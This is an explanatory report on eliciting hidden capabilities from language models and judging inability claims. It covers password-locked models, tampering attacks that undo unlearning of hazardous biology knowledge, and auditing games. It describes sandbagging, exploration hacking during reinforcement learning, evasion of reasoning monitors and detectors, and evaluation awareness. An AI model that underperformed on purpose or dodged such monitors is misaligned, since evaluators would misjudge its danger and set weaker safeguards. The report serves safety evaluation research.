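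Repeated sampling is a better check of whether training revealed a capability or taught it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) cites a finding by Yue and colleagues that pretrained models can match or beat their post-trained versions if both get enough tries at each problem. In such cases the training has mostly turned rare successes into common ones. But sampling can miss a strategy that training would reach. If a strategy takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will produce the full sequence about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. Reinforcement learning could still build up the strategy by rewarding partial progress. Whether the model had that strategy before training depends largely on what counts as having it.

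### Planting a known ability

With an ordinary model, nobody can check whether these criteria work because nobody knows the right answer. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by training models to hide an ability. The models gave strong answers when the prompt contained a password and imitated a much weaker model when it did not. The researchers then tried to recover the strong performance without the password, using the score with the password as a known ceiling.

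The experiments covered coding problems, competition mathematics, explanations of bugs in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The main models had about 7 billion parameters. On the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, even though the ability was just as certainly present. A worked solution gives the model much more information about what the evaluator wants than a single-letter answer does, so the number of examples means little unless the evaluator knows how much information each one provides.

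The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. Locked models given demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, improved but often stayed well below the ceiling, however many they received. Greenblatt and colleagues noted that this weakened the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation by Anthropic, which had fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude. On the bug explanations, even good reference answers left a large gap. Demonstrations from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate closed the gap, but an evaluator of a real model has no such source.

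Training also restored abilities that it did not cover. After training on 512 examples from one category of problems, models usually recovered their performance in other categories as fully as they did after training on a mixed set, although this varied on MMLU. Performance in other categories often recovered even when each category had its own password. This supports treating gains on other tasks as a sign that an ability was already there, at least when the training could not plausibly have taught both subjects.

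Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning without demonstrations, with a simple reward for correct answers. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and bug explanation, as long as the locked model's visible answers were good enough at the start. In mathematics, a locked model that imitated the very weak Pythia-1B rarely found a good solution to reinforce, and the results were worse. A model locked to produce random text did not recover. Both models had the ability, so a failed attempt at reinforcement learning is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability.

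Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made the hidden ability harder to reach by adding circuit-breaking, which trains the model's internal representations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the actual capability of both the ordinary locked models and the circuit-broken ones. Activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal states while it runs, failed on both. On code generation, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability. An evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that this model could not write the code. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, and their results suggest that combining techniques also helps.

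Prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the start of the model's answer, needs no demonstrations or training. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that prefilling partly recovered the suppressed capability in similar locked models.

Planted abilities may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones. For most of the tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues locked models using strong answers from a model they had trained specifically for that task, and they caution that this may have made the hidden ability easier to bring out. Locking a model by fine-tuning may also change it only superficially, so they compared small models on a toy task. Models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards, though still not much. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025)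 also warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

### Suppressed and missing knowledge

"Unlearning" is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then tried to bring the knowledge back. They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test that serves as a stand-in for more dangerous information. The original model scored 70%, and guessing gives 25%.

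They used input attacks, which change only the prompt, and tampering attacks, which change the model's parameters or internal states. The table gives the scores for four of the eight methods and the share of the lost score that tampering recovered.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Loss recovered by tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% | all |
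| Representation Rerouting (a form of circuit-breaking) | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% |

Representation Rerouting appears to have erased the knowledge when tested only with input attacks, since the best of them left the model close to guessing. But tampering raised the score to 66%. TAR kept the score low after tampering, but it also left the model with poor basic fluency, so the low score may reflect general damage as much as successful removal.

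Fine-tuning was quick and especially effective. All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 parameter updates. For six of the eight methods, a single update on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points.

Such quick training could have taught the model only a limited amount. WMDP-Bio has more than a thousand questions on many topics, and 128 pieces of text can't contain the answers to most of them. It is also hard to see how one small change to the parameters could add hundreds of separate facts, but it could weaken a mechanism that was blocking them. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who in 2023 described fine-tuning as typically adding a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

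Fast learning alone doesn't show that a model already had a capability, though, because a capable model may also learn new material quickly. *Deep Ignorance* provides a comparison. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on the full data and some on data with certain documents filtered out. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords, which was less than a tenth of the data. The models trained on filtered data showed no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

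The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The same researchers' baselines, models trained on unfiltered data and then circuit-broken, withstood less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, quickly undid the circuit-breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores. Since WikiText did not teach the filtered models the answers, the circuit-broken models must have had them already.

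Even so, a higher score does not always mean more knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also mixed false biology documents into the training data to try to make the filtered models know even less, but this often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the biology text helped the models exploit patterns in the test. For example, choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio, so they mainly used harder subsets. Judging by what the training examples contain can therefore be misleading, because these documents did not contain the answers, yet the rise in scores probably did not come from hidden knowledge either.

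### Training without outside answers

The most direct way to rule out teaching is to give the model no answers from outside at all. Wen and colleagues developed a method that fine-tunes a pretrained model on labels the model itself has produced. For a set of questions $x_i$, it searches for labels $y_i$ that give a high value of

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) - I(D)$$

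The sum measures how confidently the model predicts each label given all the other labelled examples, $D_{-i}$. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both marked correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the penalty for contradictions, the method could get a high score by giving every question the same label.

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the method reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for training on the correct labels. On judging solutions to school mathematics problems, it reached 77.0%, compared with 78.1%. On guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, the model reached about 80%, the same as with correct labels, while human annotators managed 60%. A human could not have taught the model to do this well by labelling examples. Wen and colleagues could not inspect the pretraining data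 of the Llama models they used, so some of the answers may have been in it. That would help explain where the ability came from, but the model would still have had it before they applied the method.

The method only works if the model can work out what the task is. Wen and colleagues built a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but they told the model only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than chance. The model could presumably have spotted the word "sun" if asked, so it failed because it was never told what to look for. An evaluator who cannot specify a dangerous skill precisely may have the same problem.

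Wen and colleagues also trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet with a reward model that used no human labels. On average, it matched a version trained with human labels, but it scored lower in mathematics and coding. They suspect that the human labels were better in those subjects.

### Information that a model does not state

Researchers can also look for an ability inside the model by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from the model's internal states. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict three labels for each user request: whether it needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world, as booking a flight does. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three labels right for 94.0% of requests, before the model had written a word. When the model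 stated the labels itself, it got all three right for 68.0%.

The 26-point gap is weaker evidence of hidden ability than it looks, because the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests while the model was given four examples in its prompt. Simple classifiers that used only the text of the requests reached 83–86%, which means much of the probes' success was possible without Llama. On requests with misleading wording, however, the probes scored 60% and those classifiers 36–39%, which suggests that Llama's internal states hold more than surface cues.

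Most of the gap came from judging whether a request needed outside information, where the probes scored 97% and the model 79%. On whether a request would change something in the world, the probes scored 99% and the model 98%. Perhaps the model had the relevant information but applied a different standard from the researchers' for what counts as needing outside information. Fine-tuning the model on the same 1,600 requests would be a fairer comparison.

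The test concerns what a request requires, not what the model can do. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the model uses information about those requirements when it chooses a tool. A probe can find the components of an ability in a model that cannot combine them into an answer.

### Capability as a cost

A person who wants to misuse a model has little reason to care whether training reveals an ability or teaches it. What matters to them is how much it takes to get there. For misuse risk, then, it may be more useful to ask for the lowest cost of reaching a dangerous level of performance $\delta$:

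$$\mathrm{Cost}(M, \delta) = \min_e \{\, c(e) : \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}[m(M_e; q)] \ge \delta \,\}$$

The notation follows the earlier formula for $\mathrm{Cap}(M)$, with $c(e)$ added to measure the money, data, skill and access that method $e$ requires. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' program length is one such measure, based on size instead of money. On this approach, a textbook in the prompt, a million examples and a long run of reinforcement learning all count as methods, each with its own $c(e)$.

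Measured this way, the results on missing knowledge look less reassuring. The fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, probably about $100 in rental costs. The filtered models withstood an attack at that price, but this is little evidence that they would withstand one with a thousand times the budget. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested, including filtering combined with circuit-breaking, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with putting the relevant text in the prompt.

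The obvious objection is that cost makes capability depend on the attacker. The same model would count as capable for a well-funded laboratory but not for a teenager with a chat account. Its capability would also change when computing became cheaper, even if the model stayed the same. With enough money, an attacker could even replace the parameters by training a new model from scratch, so every model would have every ability at some price.

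Comparing the effort required with different models addresses the last part of the objection. If reaching the ability takes as much effort with this model as with the best available alternative, the model has added nothing. Any effort it saves is a form of capability gain. This measure still depends on who the attacker is, but so does the risk.

However, the effort needed to misuse a model is a poor guide to what knowledge is in its parameters. A developer needs to know what is there to tell whether unlearning deleted the knowledge or only blocked it, as does an evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding an ability. Two models could be equally hard to misuse, one because its knowledge is well suppressed and the other because it never had any. A newly discovered prompt could suddenly make the first model easy to misuse, while the second would still need someone to supply the knowledge.

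## Models that underperform on purpose

A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could, to avoid the consequences of a high score, such as retraining or a stricter decision about its release. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because evaluators would have to compare the model's score with its true ability, which they may not know.

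### One reply with five explanations

Suppose an evaluator shows a model a protocol for copying DNA and says that the experiment produced nothing. The protocol omits magnesium, which the copying enzyme needs. The model suggests checking the temperatures, the reagents and the sample quality. This is sensible general advice, but it misses the error and earns no marks. The model's reply could have at least five different causes.

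| Explanation | How it leads to the vague reply | What might raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | The model cannot work out what is missing. | Teaching it the relevant biology |
| Refusal | Safety training makes the model keep to generalities when a question involves laboratory biology. | Putting the question to a helpful-only version |
| Imitation of human limits | The question reads like a post on a student forum, and the model writes what a student would probably reply. | Asking for an experienced biologist's answer |
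| Awareness of being tested | The model treats the question as an exercise with nothing at stake and answers carelessly. | Presenting the question as part of ordinary work |
| Sandbagging | The model identifies the missing magnesium but leaves it out to avoid a high score. | Training it briefly on correct answers |

These explanations can overlap. A model has to treat a question as a test before it can sandbag strategically, but a model that recognises a test may still do its best. Brief training may also improve an honest model's performance, so an improvement does not prove that the model was sandbagging.

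A very low score on a multiple-choice test can be a sign that the test-taker is underperforming on purpose. Neuropsychologists use such scores to detect patients who feign an impairment, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies the same method to language models. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and has less than one chance in a thousand of getting 10 or fewer. A score of 10 therefore suggests that the person recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

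Small models that researchers told to underperform instead tended to favour one position in the list of options, which usually gives a score close to chance. Evaluators can also look for that pattern, but *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate both an honest model's score and its spread of answers.

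### The first demonstrations

In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues were the first to show that leading models could follow instructions to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues reported in *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) that fine-tuned models could do this too. Models could also adjust their performance to resemble that of a less capable system, so a dishonest developer could in principle make a dangerous model look mediocre.

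The researchers had asked for the low scores, so these experiments showed that models could sandbag but not that they were inclined to. Later in 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that some leading models strategically underperformed in artificial scenarios, and *Below-Chance Blindness* describes this behaviour as spontaneous.

A model that tries to underperform may fail. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers used prompts to make models more aware of being tested, and the models underperformed more. But on coding tasks, the models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to do badly and then produced correct code. Evaluators who can read the reasoning would notice such an intention, though not every time. Li and Siegel (2025) told models to underperform on purpose and warned them that another model was monitoring their reasoning,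 and the models evaded the monitor 16–36% of the time.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025), researchers from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI tested whether evaluators could identify sandbagging models. A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the tests. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had trained the models. To win, the blue team had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every honest one, with clear evidence for each accusation.

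The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B. The red team had trained them to imitate the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B when the password was missing. Cedar underperformed on most of the tests, while Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. Because they copied a real weak model, their mistakes resembled those of a model that lacked the ability. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar answered 8 without the password and correctly answered 11 with it.

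The three honest models were decoys. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched to Greek, Chinese or Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a copy of the small Llama model with extra layers that only made it look bigger.

The game had two phases. In the first, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the team assigned to each model.

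| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would have classified 2.5 correctly on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. The researchers think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities because the rules required extreme values to win, but it still misclassified most of the models.

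The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, and accused honest models of sandbagging after reading theirs. Yew, for example, repeated commands that had already failed. A small model might do this, but the team expected a more capable model and took it as a sign that Yew was pretending. Changing the prompt was no more reliable, because many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, helped honest models as much as sandbagging ones.

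The probes came closest to success in the first phase. The blue team had trained them to distinguish honest from dishonest statements, and their readings on Cedar were clearly elevated across many tests. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and the team did not trust them enough to accuse Cedar. The probes did not work on Oak.

### Why demonstrations worked and anti-refusal training did not

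In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned four of the five models, each time on a single transcript of a stronger model solving one problem from a test. This raised Cedar's scores above those it achieved with its password. The team ran out of time to train Yew or to try the method on Oak's hacking exercises. When the researchers tried it on those exercises after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 points, compared with only 13 when Oak was given its password.

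A sandbagging model already has a strong way of answering and a weak one, so training only has to make it use the strong one. A single training example can be enough, as it was for the locked models in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments. The improvement may not spread to other kinds of task, though. Training Cedar on science questions did raise its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points, but Oak, which sandbagged only on those exercises, did not improve on them after training on other tasks.

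The blue team also tried anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither sandbagging model improved and most scores got worse, probably because Cedar and Oak underperformed by giving complete but wrong answers, not by refusing. Anti-refusal training had worked on locked models in earlier studies, but those studies often used training data much closer to the test.

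Training on demonstrations also improved some honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, and the small Llama model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test itself, which tends to exaggerate every gain.

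False alarms like these matter a lot if sandbagging is rare. Suppose one model in 50 sandbags, and a detector catches every model that does but also flags a fifth of the honest ones. About nine in ten flagged models would be honest.

An evaluator who only wants an accurate score can avoid this problem by training every model on demonstrations, because it then matters much less whether a gain came from ending deliberate underperformance or from fixing poor elicitation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends that developers do this in the short term. Evaluators still need detection to find out whether a model tends to deceive, since a corrected score does not reveal this. The paper's game had only one blue team, and both sandbagging models in the final came from the same original model, so it cannot provide reliable error rates for any method.

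### Noise injection and detectors under attack

Noise injection makes small random changes to a model's parameters. This should make an honest model worse, but it may disrupt whatever causes a sandbagging model to underperform and so raise its score. Tice and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2024, measured the effect with an improvement ratio:

$$\xi = \frac{\text{best accuracy at any noise level}}{\text{accuracy without noise}}$$

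After the auditing game, the researchers tried a version of this on Cedar and Oak. The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. A model that starts at 40% would reach about 44% with the first ratio and about 42% with the second. The ratio uses the best of several noisy results, so luck alone can push it above 1. Models that were merely told to sandbag were much easier to expose, with ratios of around 2.

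A detector may also fail once an attacker knows how it works. Soopal and colleagues trained small models to fail school mathematics problems whenever the prompt announced an audit. They then tested a detector that compared the wording of the models' answers with and without the announcement. At first, it ranked a sandbagged answer as more suspicious than a normal one 97.8% of the time. After the researchers retrained the model twice to avoid the signs the detector used, this fell to 56.0%, close to guessing. The model's accuracy still dropped by at least 40 points when the prompt announced an audit.

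One of their probes could distinguish the sandbagging model from its original, but it also flagged 99% of the examples from harmlessly fine-tuned models, so it was detecting fine-tuning rather than sandbagging. Probes trained to distinguish sandbagging models from harmless counterparts worked within a single training run, but they met the researchers' standard in only one of five cases when tested on runs not used in their training.

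Soopal and colleagues also found a case where training on demonstrations failed. They fine-tuned a sandbagging model on 50 correct solutions, none of which contained the audit announcement. When they tested it with the announcement, its accuracy was 1%, compared with 4% before. Because an evaluator does not know what triggers the underperformance, the demonstrations probably have to match the test in every detail, even those that seem irrelevant.

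### Exploration hacking

Reinforcement learning needs a model to produce some good answers that can be reinforced. In exploration hacking, the model deliberately avoids producing them during training, so its score does not rise and the evaluator may conclude that the model has reached its limit.

In one common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem. The training compares the reward for each attempt, $R_i$, with the average for the group, $\bar{R}$, and the spread of rewards, $\sigma_R$:

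$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Attempts with a positive value become more likely and those with a negative value less likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and no attempt becomes more likely. A model that could solve a problem most of the time, but gives a good answer only once in 100,000 attempts, has about a 90% chance of giving none in 10,000 attempts.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can keep underperforming on purpose during real training. They trained 14-billion-parameter models to resist it. One passed about 65% of the checks on coding problems in normal use and about 20% when the task appeared to be a safety test. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the lower figure. On biology questions, another model improved with training when nothing suggested a test but got worse when something did. Models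 that had only been told to underperform resisted much less. On one coding benchmark, training restored one of these models to its normal level within 100 steps, whereas a model trained to resist was still underperforming after 500.

Several countermeasures worked. Another language model could distinguish the resisting models from less capable ones by reading their reasoning, and often from their answers alone. Adding moderate noise to the resisting models' parameters temporarily raised their scores. Giving partial credit made resistance harder, because attempts that pass different numbers of checks earn different rewards. Training on correct demonstrations, which does not depend on the model's own attempts, restored the biology model's performance after 10 updates. Half of those demonstrations included the cue that the model associated with testing, which may be why they succeeded where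 Soopal and colleagues' demonstrations failed. Jang and colleagues caution that their models reasoned openly about underperforming, so a model that did not would be harder to catch.

They also examined 12 leading models that nobody had trained to resist. Each model took a virology test and could find files describing a supposed training process. Another model read their reasoning and labelled 17.9% of the trials as exploration hacking when the files gave the least information, and 23.3% when they gave the most. With 240 trials in each condition, that difference could be due to chance. Many models reasoned about the training without doing worse on purpose. When the researchers put only minimal information directly into the instructions, exploration hacking was rare. No training took place in these trials, so they show what models considered doing but not whether they could have resisted.

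### Evidence from released models

Developers mostly publish figures on evaluation awareness, not on how often models sandbag. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the broader term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI uses another model to look for metagaming in the written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol metagamed more than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, especially on impossible coding tasks. It almost never did so when OpenAI had it continue real conversations from earlier users.

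The trade outlet Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra samples at high reasoning effort. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that one measure put that model's awareness above its recent predecessors', but data from an automated testing tool suggested the opposite. Anthropic believed the tool was wrong.

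These counts include only what a model writes down. A model might respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, or mention a test and still answer normally. OpenAI therefore also has a grader read the reasoning and estimate, from 0 to 100, how far metagaming undermines each result, but it admits that this method cannot establish cause. It suggests treating affected tests much like tests whose questions have leaked into the training data.

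A more direct approach is to change the model's awareness of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. According to the blogger pytholic, Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, and the model then stopped mentioning the test.

Evaluation awareness also affects tests of behaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test based on the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. If Astra recognised the test, it might have behaved well for that reason. OpenAI cautions in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider this result alongside the findings on awareness.

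Refusals are easier to adjust for than sandbagging. For a set of 60 biology questions, OpenAI reports both the measured score and a score that counts every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct. GPT-5.4 scored 65% on the first and 83.8% on the second. If it had answered the withheld questions as accurately as the rest, it would have scored about 80%, which is the level OpenAI uses as a warning threshold. No similar correction exists for sandbagging, because nobody can count the answers a model got wrong on purpose. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound.

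### Whether sandbagging matters yet

Jang and colleagues conclude that current leading models lack a natural propensity for exploration hacking. To hide an ability, a model must underperform consistently, because one that does so only now and then will still reveal the ability over many attempts. It would also have to keep its plan out of its written reasoning, and models are still poor at controlling what they write there. When OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol to shape its reasoning in particular ways, the model complied in 1.3% of cases where the reasoning ran to about 5,000 tokens, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

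Sandbagging also does little harm when the developer already assumes the model has the capability. OpenAI, for example, applies the precautions for its "High" risk level in biology and cybersecurity to the whole GPT-5.6 family. A hidden ability would matter more for the "Critical" level, which OpenAI judged none of these models had reached.

Near a threshold, though, occasional sandbagging could be enough to bring a model's score below it. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 84.1% on the same biology questions, with refusals counted as correct. If it had deliberately missed one in 20 of the questions it could answer, it would have scored 79.9%, just below the 80% threshold. OpenAI used several tests, so one low score would not have decided the assessment, but a model that deliberately underperformed on one test might do so on others.

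The reassuring evidence also depends heavily on being able to read a model's reasoning, and Forkast reports that some researchers worry this has become harder with Astra. Underperformance can also have causes other than the model's own goals, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* lists a malicious developer and shallow unlearning among them.

Current models probably do not hide large abilities consistently across many tests. However, no published method can rule out smaller or more selective underperformance, and evaluation awareness is common enough that evaluators should not assume a model is performing as well as it can. When a low score would justify weaker safeguards, fine-tuning the model on demonstrations that closely match the test is a modest precaution that also corrects for ordinary poor elicitation.

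The precaution is hardest to apply to open-ended work such as research, where evaluators may be unable to write a good example answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* suggests using reinforcement learning for such tasks if people can judge the results reliably, but exploration hacking is meant to defeat that method. A model could also perform well whenever it appeared to be in training and keep underperforming elsewhere.

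## From a failed test to a claimed limit

When testers fail to get a dangerous ability out of a model, the developer often concludes that nobody else will manage it either, at least until the next test. It may then release the model with lighter safeguards. This inability argument has five premises:

1. The test tasks stand for the real harm, so a model that fails them could not cause it.
2. The evaluators elicit the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers the developer is worried about.
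3. The model is not holding back.
4. Tools and methods will not improve much before the next test.
5. A safety margin covers whatever error remains.

An inequality makes it clearer what the margin has to cover. Let $\tau$ be the score at which the developer would consider the model dangerous, and $\hat{s}$ the score the evaluators measured. The developer claims that

$$\hat{s} + e_{\text{luck}} + e_{\text{methods}} + e_{\text{withheld}} + e_{\text{later}} < \tau$$

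The errors come from bad luck in a limited number of tries, the gap between the evaluators' methods and an attacker's, any performance the model withheld, and improvements before the next test. Real errors may not simply add up, and evaluators can calculate only the error due to luck from the test results alone. The premise that the tasks represent the harm is separate from these errors, and if it is false, a low score on the tasks is no reassurance.

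### Whether the tasks stand for the harm

Evaluators cannot test a model by carrying out a real attack, so they use a substitute. Clymer's essay *When does capability elicitation bound risk* divides this process into four steps. The developer chooses a measure of risk, builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it, elicits the model's best performance on the proxy, and extrapolates from that result to the measure of risk.

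The extrapolation is open to doubt. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but real attacks don't come from a question set. Real conditions may allow approaches that the evaluators never tried. A model that narrowly fails every part of a task might also learn what it lacks from material it reads while working on the task.

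One reply is to make the proxy easier than the real task and build it around steps that no attacker can avoid. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) do this with simulated computer networks in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They argue that a bad result strongly indicates that a model lacks skills it would need for an autonomous attack, though a good result would not prove that the model is dangerous. That is reasonable as long as the evaluators have thought of every route to the harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) still lists how to infer risk from test performance among the open questions.

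### What a human attacker could do

Clymer distinguishes two kinds of elicitation by what they bound. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates what the model itself might do if something in deployment triggers dangerous behaviour that the tests did not. The two kinds use overlapping techniques but require different evidence.

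For human attackers, the evaluator compares their labour and skill with the red team's. Clymer imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors. The contractors outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists who are likely to try the same thing, and each contractor is probably more skilled. If the contractors cannot do something with the model, the terrorists probably cannot do it either.

Evaluators have badly underestimated models before, though. Barnett and Thiergart cite CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaws. A project called Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. If other researchers can improve a published result this much, an attacker might too. Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or abilities.

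They also accept that evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as helpful-only models and permission to fine-tune. These advantages disappear if someone steals the parameters, and they cite experts who believe a determined state could do this. States are also hard to match because their abilities are secret. A state that already employs experts may have little use for a model weaker than they are, unless the model makes attacks much cheaper or lets the state run many at once. The Frontier Model Forum says its members' cyber thresholds mostly concern attackers with little skill and generally leave out the most skilled groups, so an inability argument built on those thresholds does not cover those groups.

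### What the model might do unprompted

Eliciting more from a model than human attackers could is not enough if the concern is what the model might do on its own. It might use abilities that no evaluator knows how to bring out, and Barnett and Thiergart think current methods cannot rule this out.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk* is more optimistic. It proposes that the developer list the ways a model might underperform, such as sandbagging, an aversion to harmful tasks, or a habit of imitating humans, and rule out each one. Helpful-only training should remove any habit that affects many kinds of task, because the habit will also appear during that training. Sandbagging could be confined to a few strategically important tasks, so the developer must either show that it is unlikely or fine-tune the model on the dangerous tasks themselves.

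Fine-tuning can only correct underperformance that occurs during training. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model underperforms only on the task of colluding with another AI system, that task has an even chance of being assigned to testing. If it is, the training doesn't correct the underperformance, and the model fails the test.

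Clymer replies that if such a model underperforms on a few tasks, its results will look odd next to its other abilities, and if it underperforms on many, ordinary training will probably remove the habit. The experiments with planted sandbagging support this only in part, because brief training often but not always restored the hidden ability. The reply is weakest for unfamiliar abilities, such as altering one's own internal states to fool a probe, because nobody knows what score to expect and so a low one would not look odd.

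### Later methods and the safety margin

Even a sound test result goes out of date. Clymer concedes that no red team can reproduce the work of everyone who will publish better scaffolds and training methods in the years after a release. He suggests repeating the tests as methods advance, with a red team that reads the same published research as the attackers. This works while the parameters stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model if the results get worse. A developer that has published the parameters can still learn that the model has become dangerous, but it cannot recall the model.

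As an early warning, some developers also test for weaker "precursor" abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that the gap between the two will always be long enough. A better elicitation method could raise both abilities at once, leaving no warning.

The safety margin is supposed to cover whatever these measures miss, but nobody knows how large it should be. The rise from 5% to 71% is roughly fourteenfold, so a developer that had allowed for a tenfold underestimate would still have set its margin too low. Developers could record how much later methods raised the scores of earlier models and base the margin on that. This would be better than guessing, but a margin wide enough for a case like Naptime would also put many harmless models over the threshold.

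### What 300 failures can establish

Luck is the easiest error to calculate, and it already limits what a failed test can support. Suppose that a model attempts a task 300 times and fails every time. If its true success rate is $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of 300 failures is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

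So the data are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1% per try. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", gives nearly the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of failures.

One per cent sounds low, but an attacker may be able to try many more times than the evaluator did. At a rate of 0.99%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0099)^{1000} \approx 0.99995$$

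Even if all of the evaluator's attempts fail, an attacker could still be almost certain to succeed. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 tries has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the evaluator would need about 58,000 failures in a row.

This does not mean the model can do the task, since its true success rate may well be zero. The tries may also fail for a shared reason, such as a missing fact, in which case the formula overstates how much repeated tries would help.

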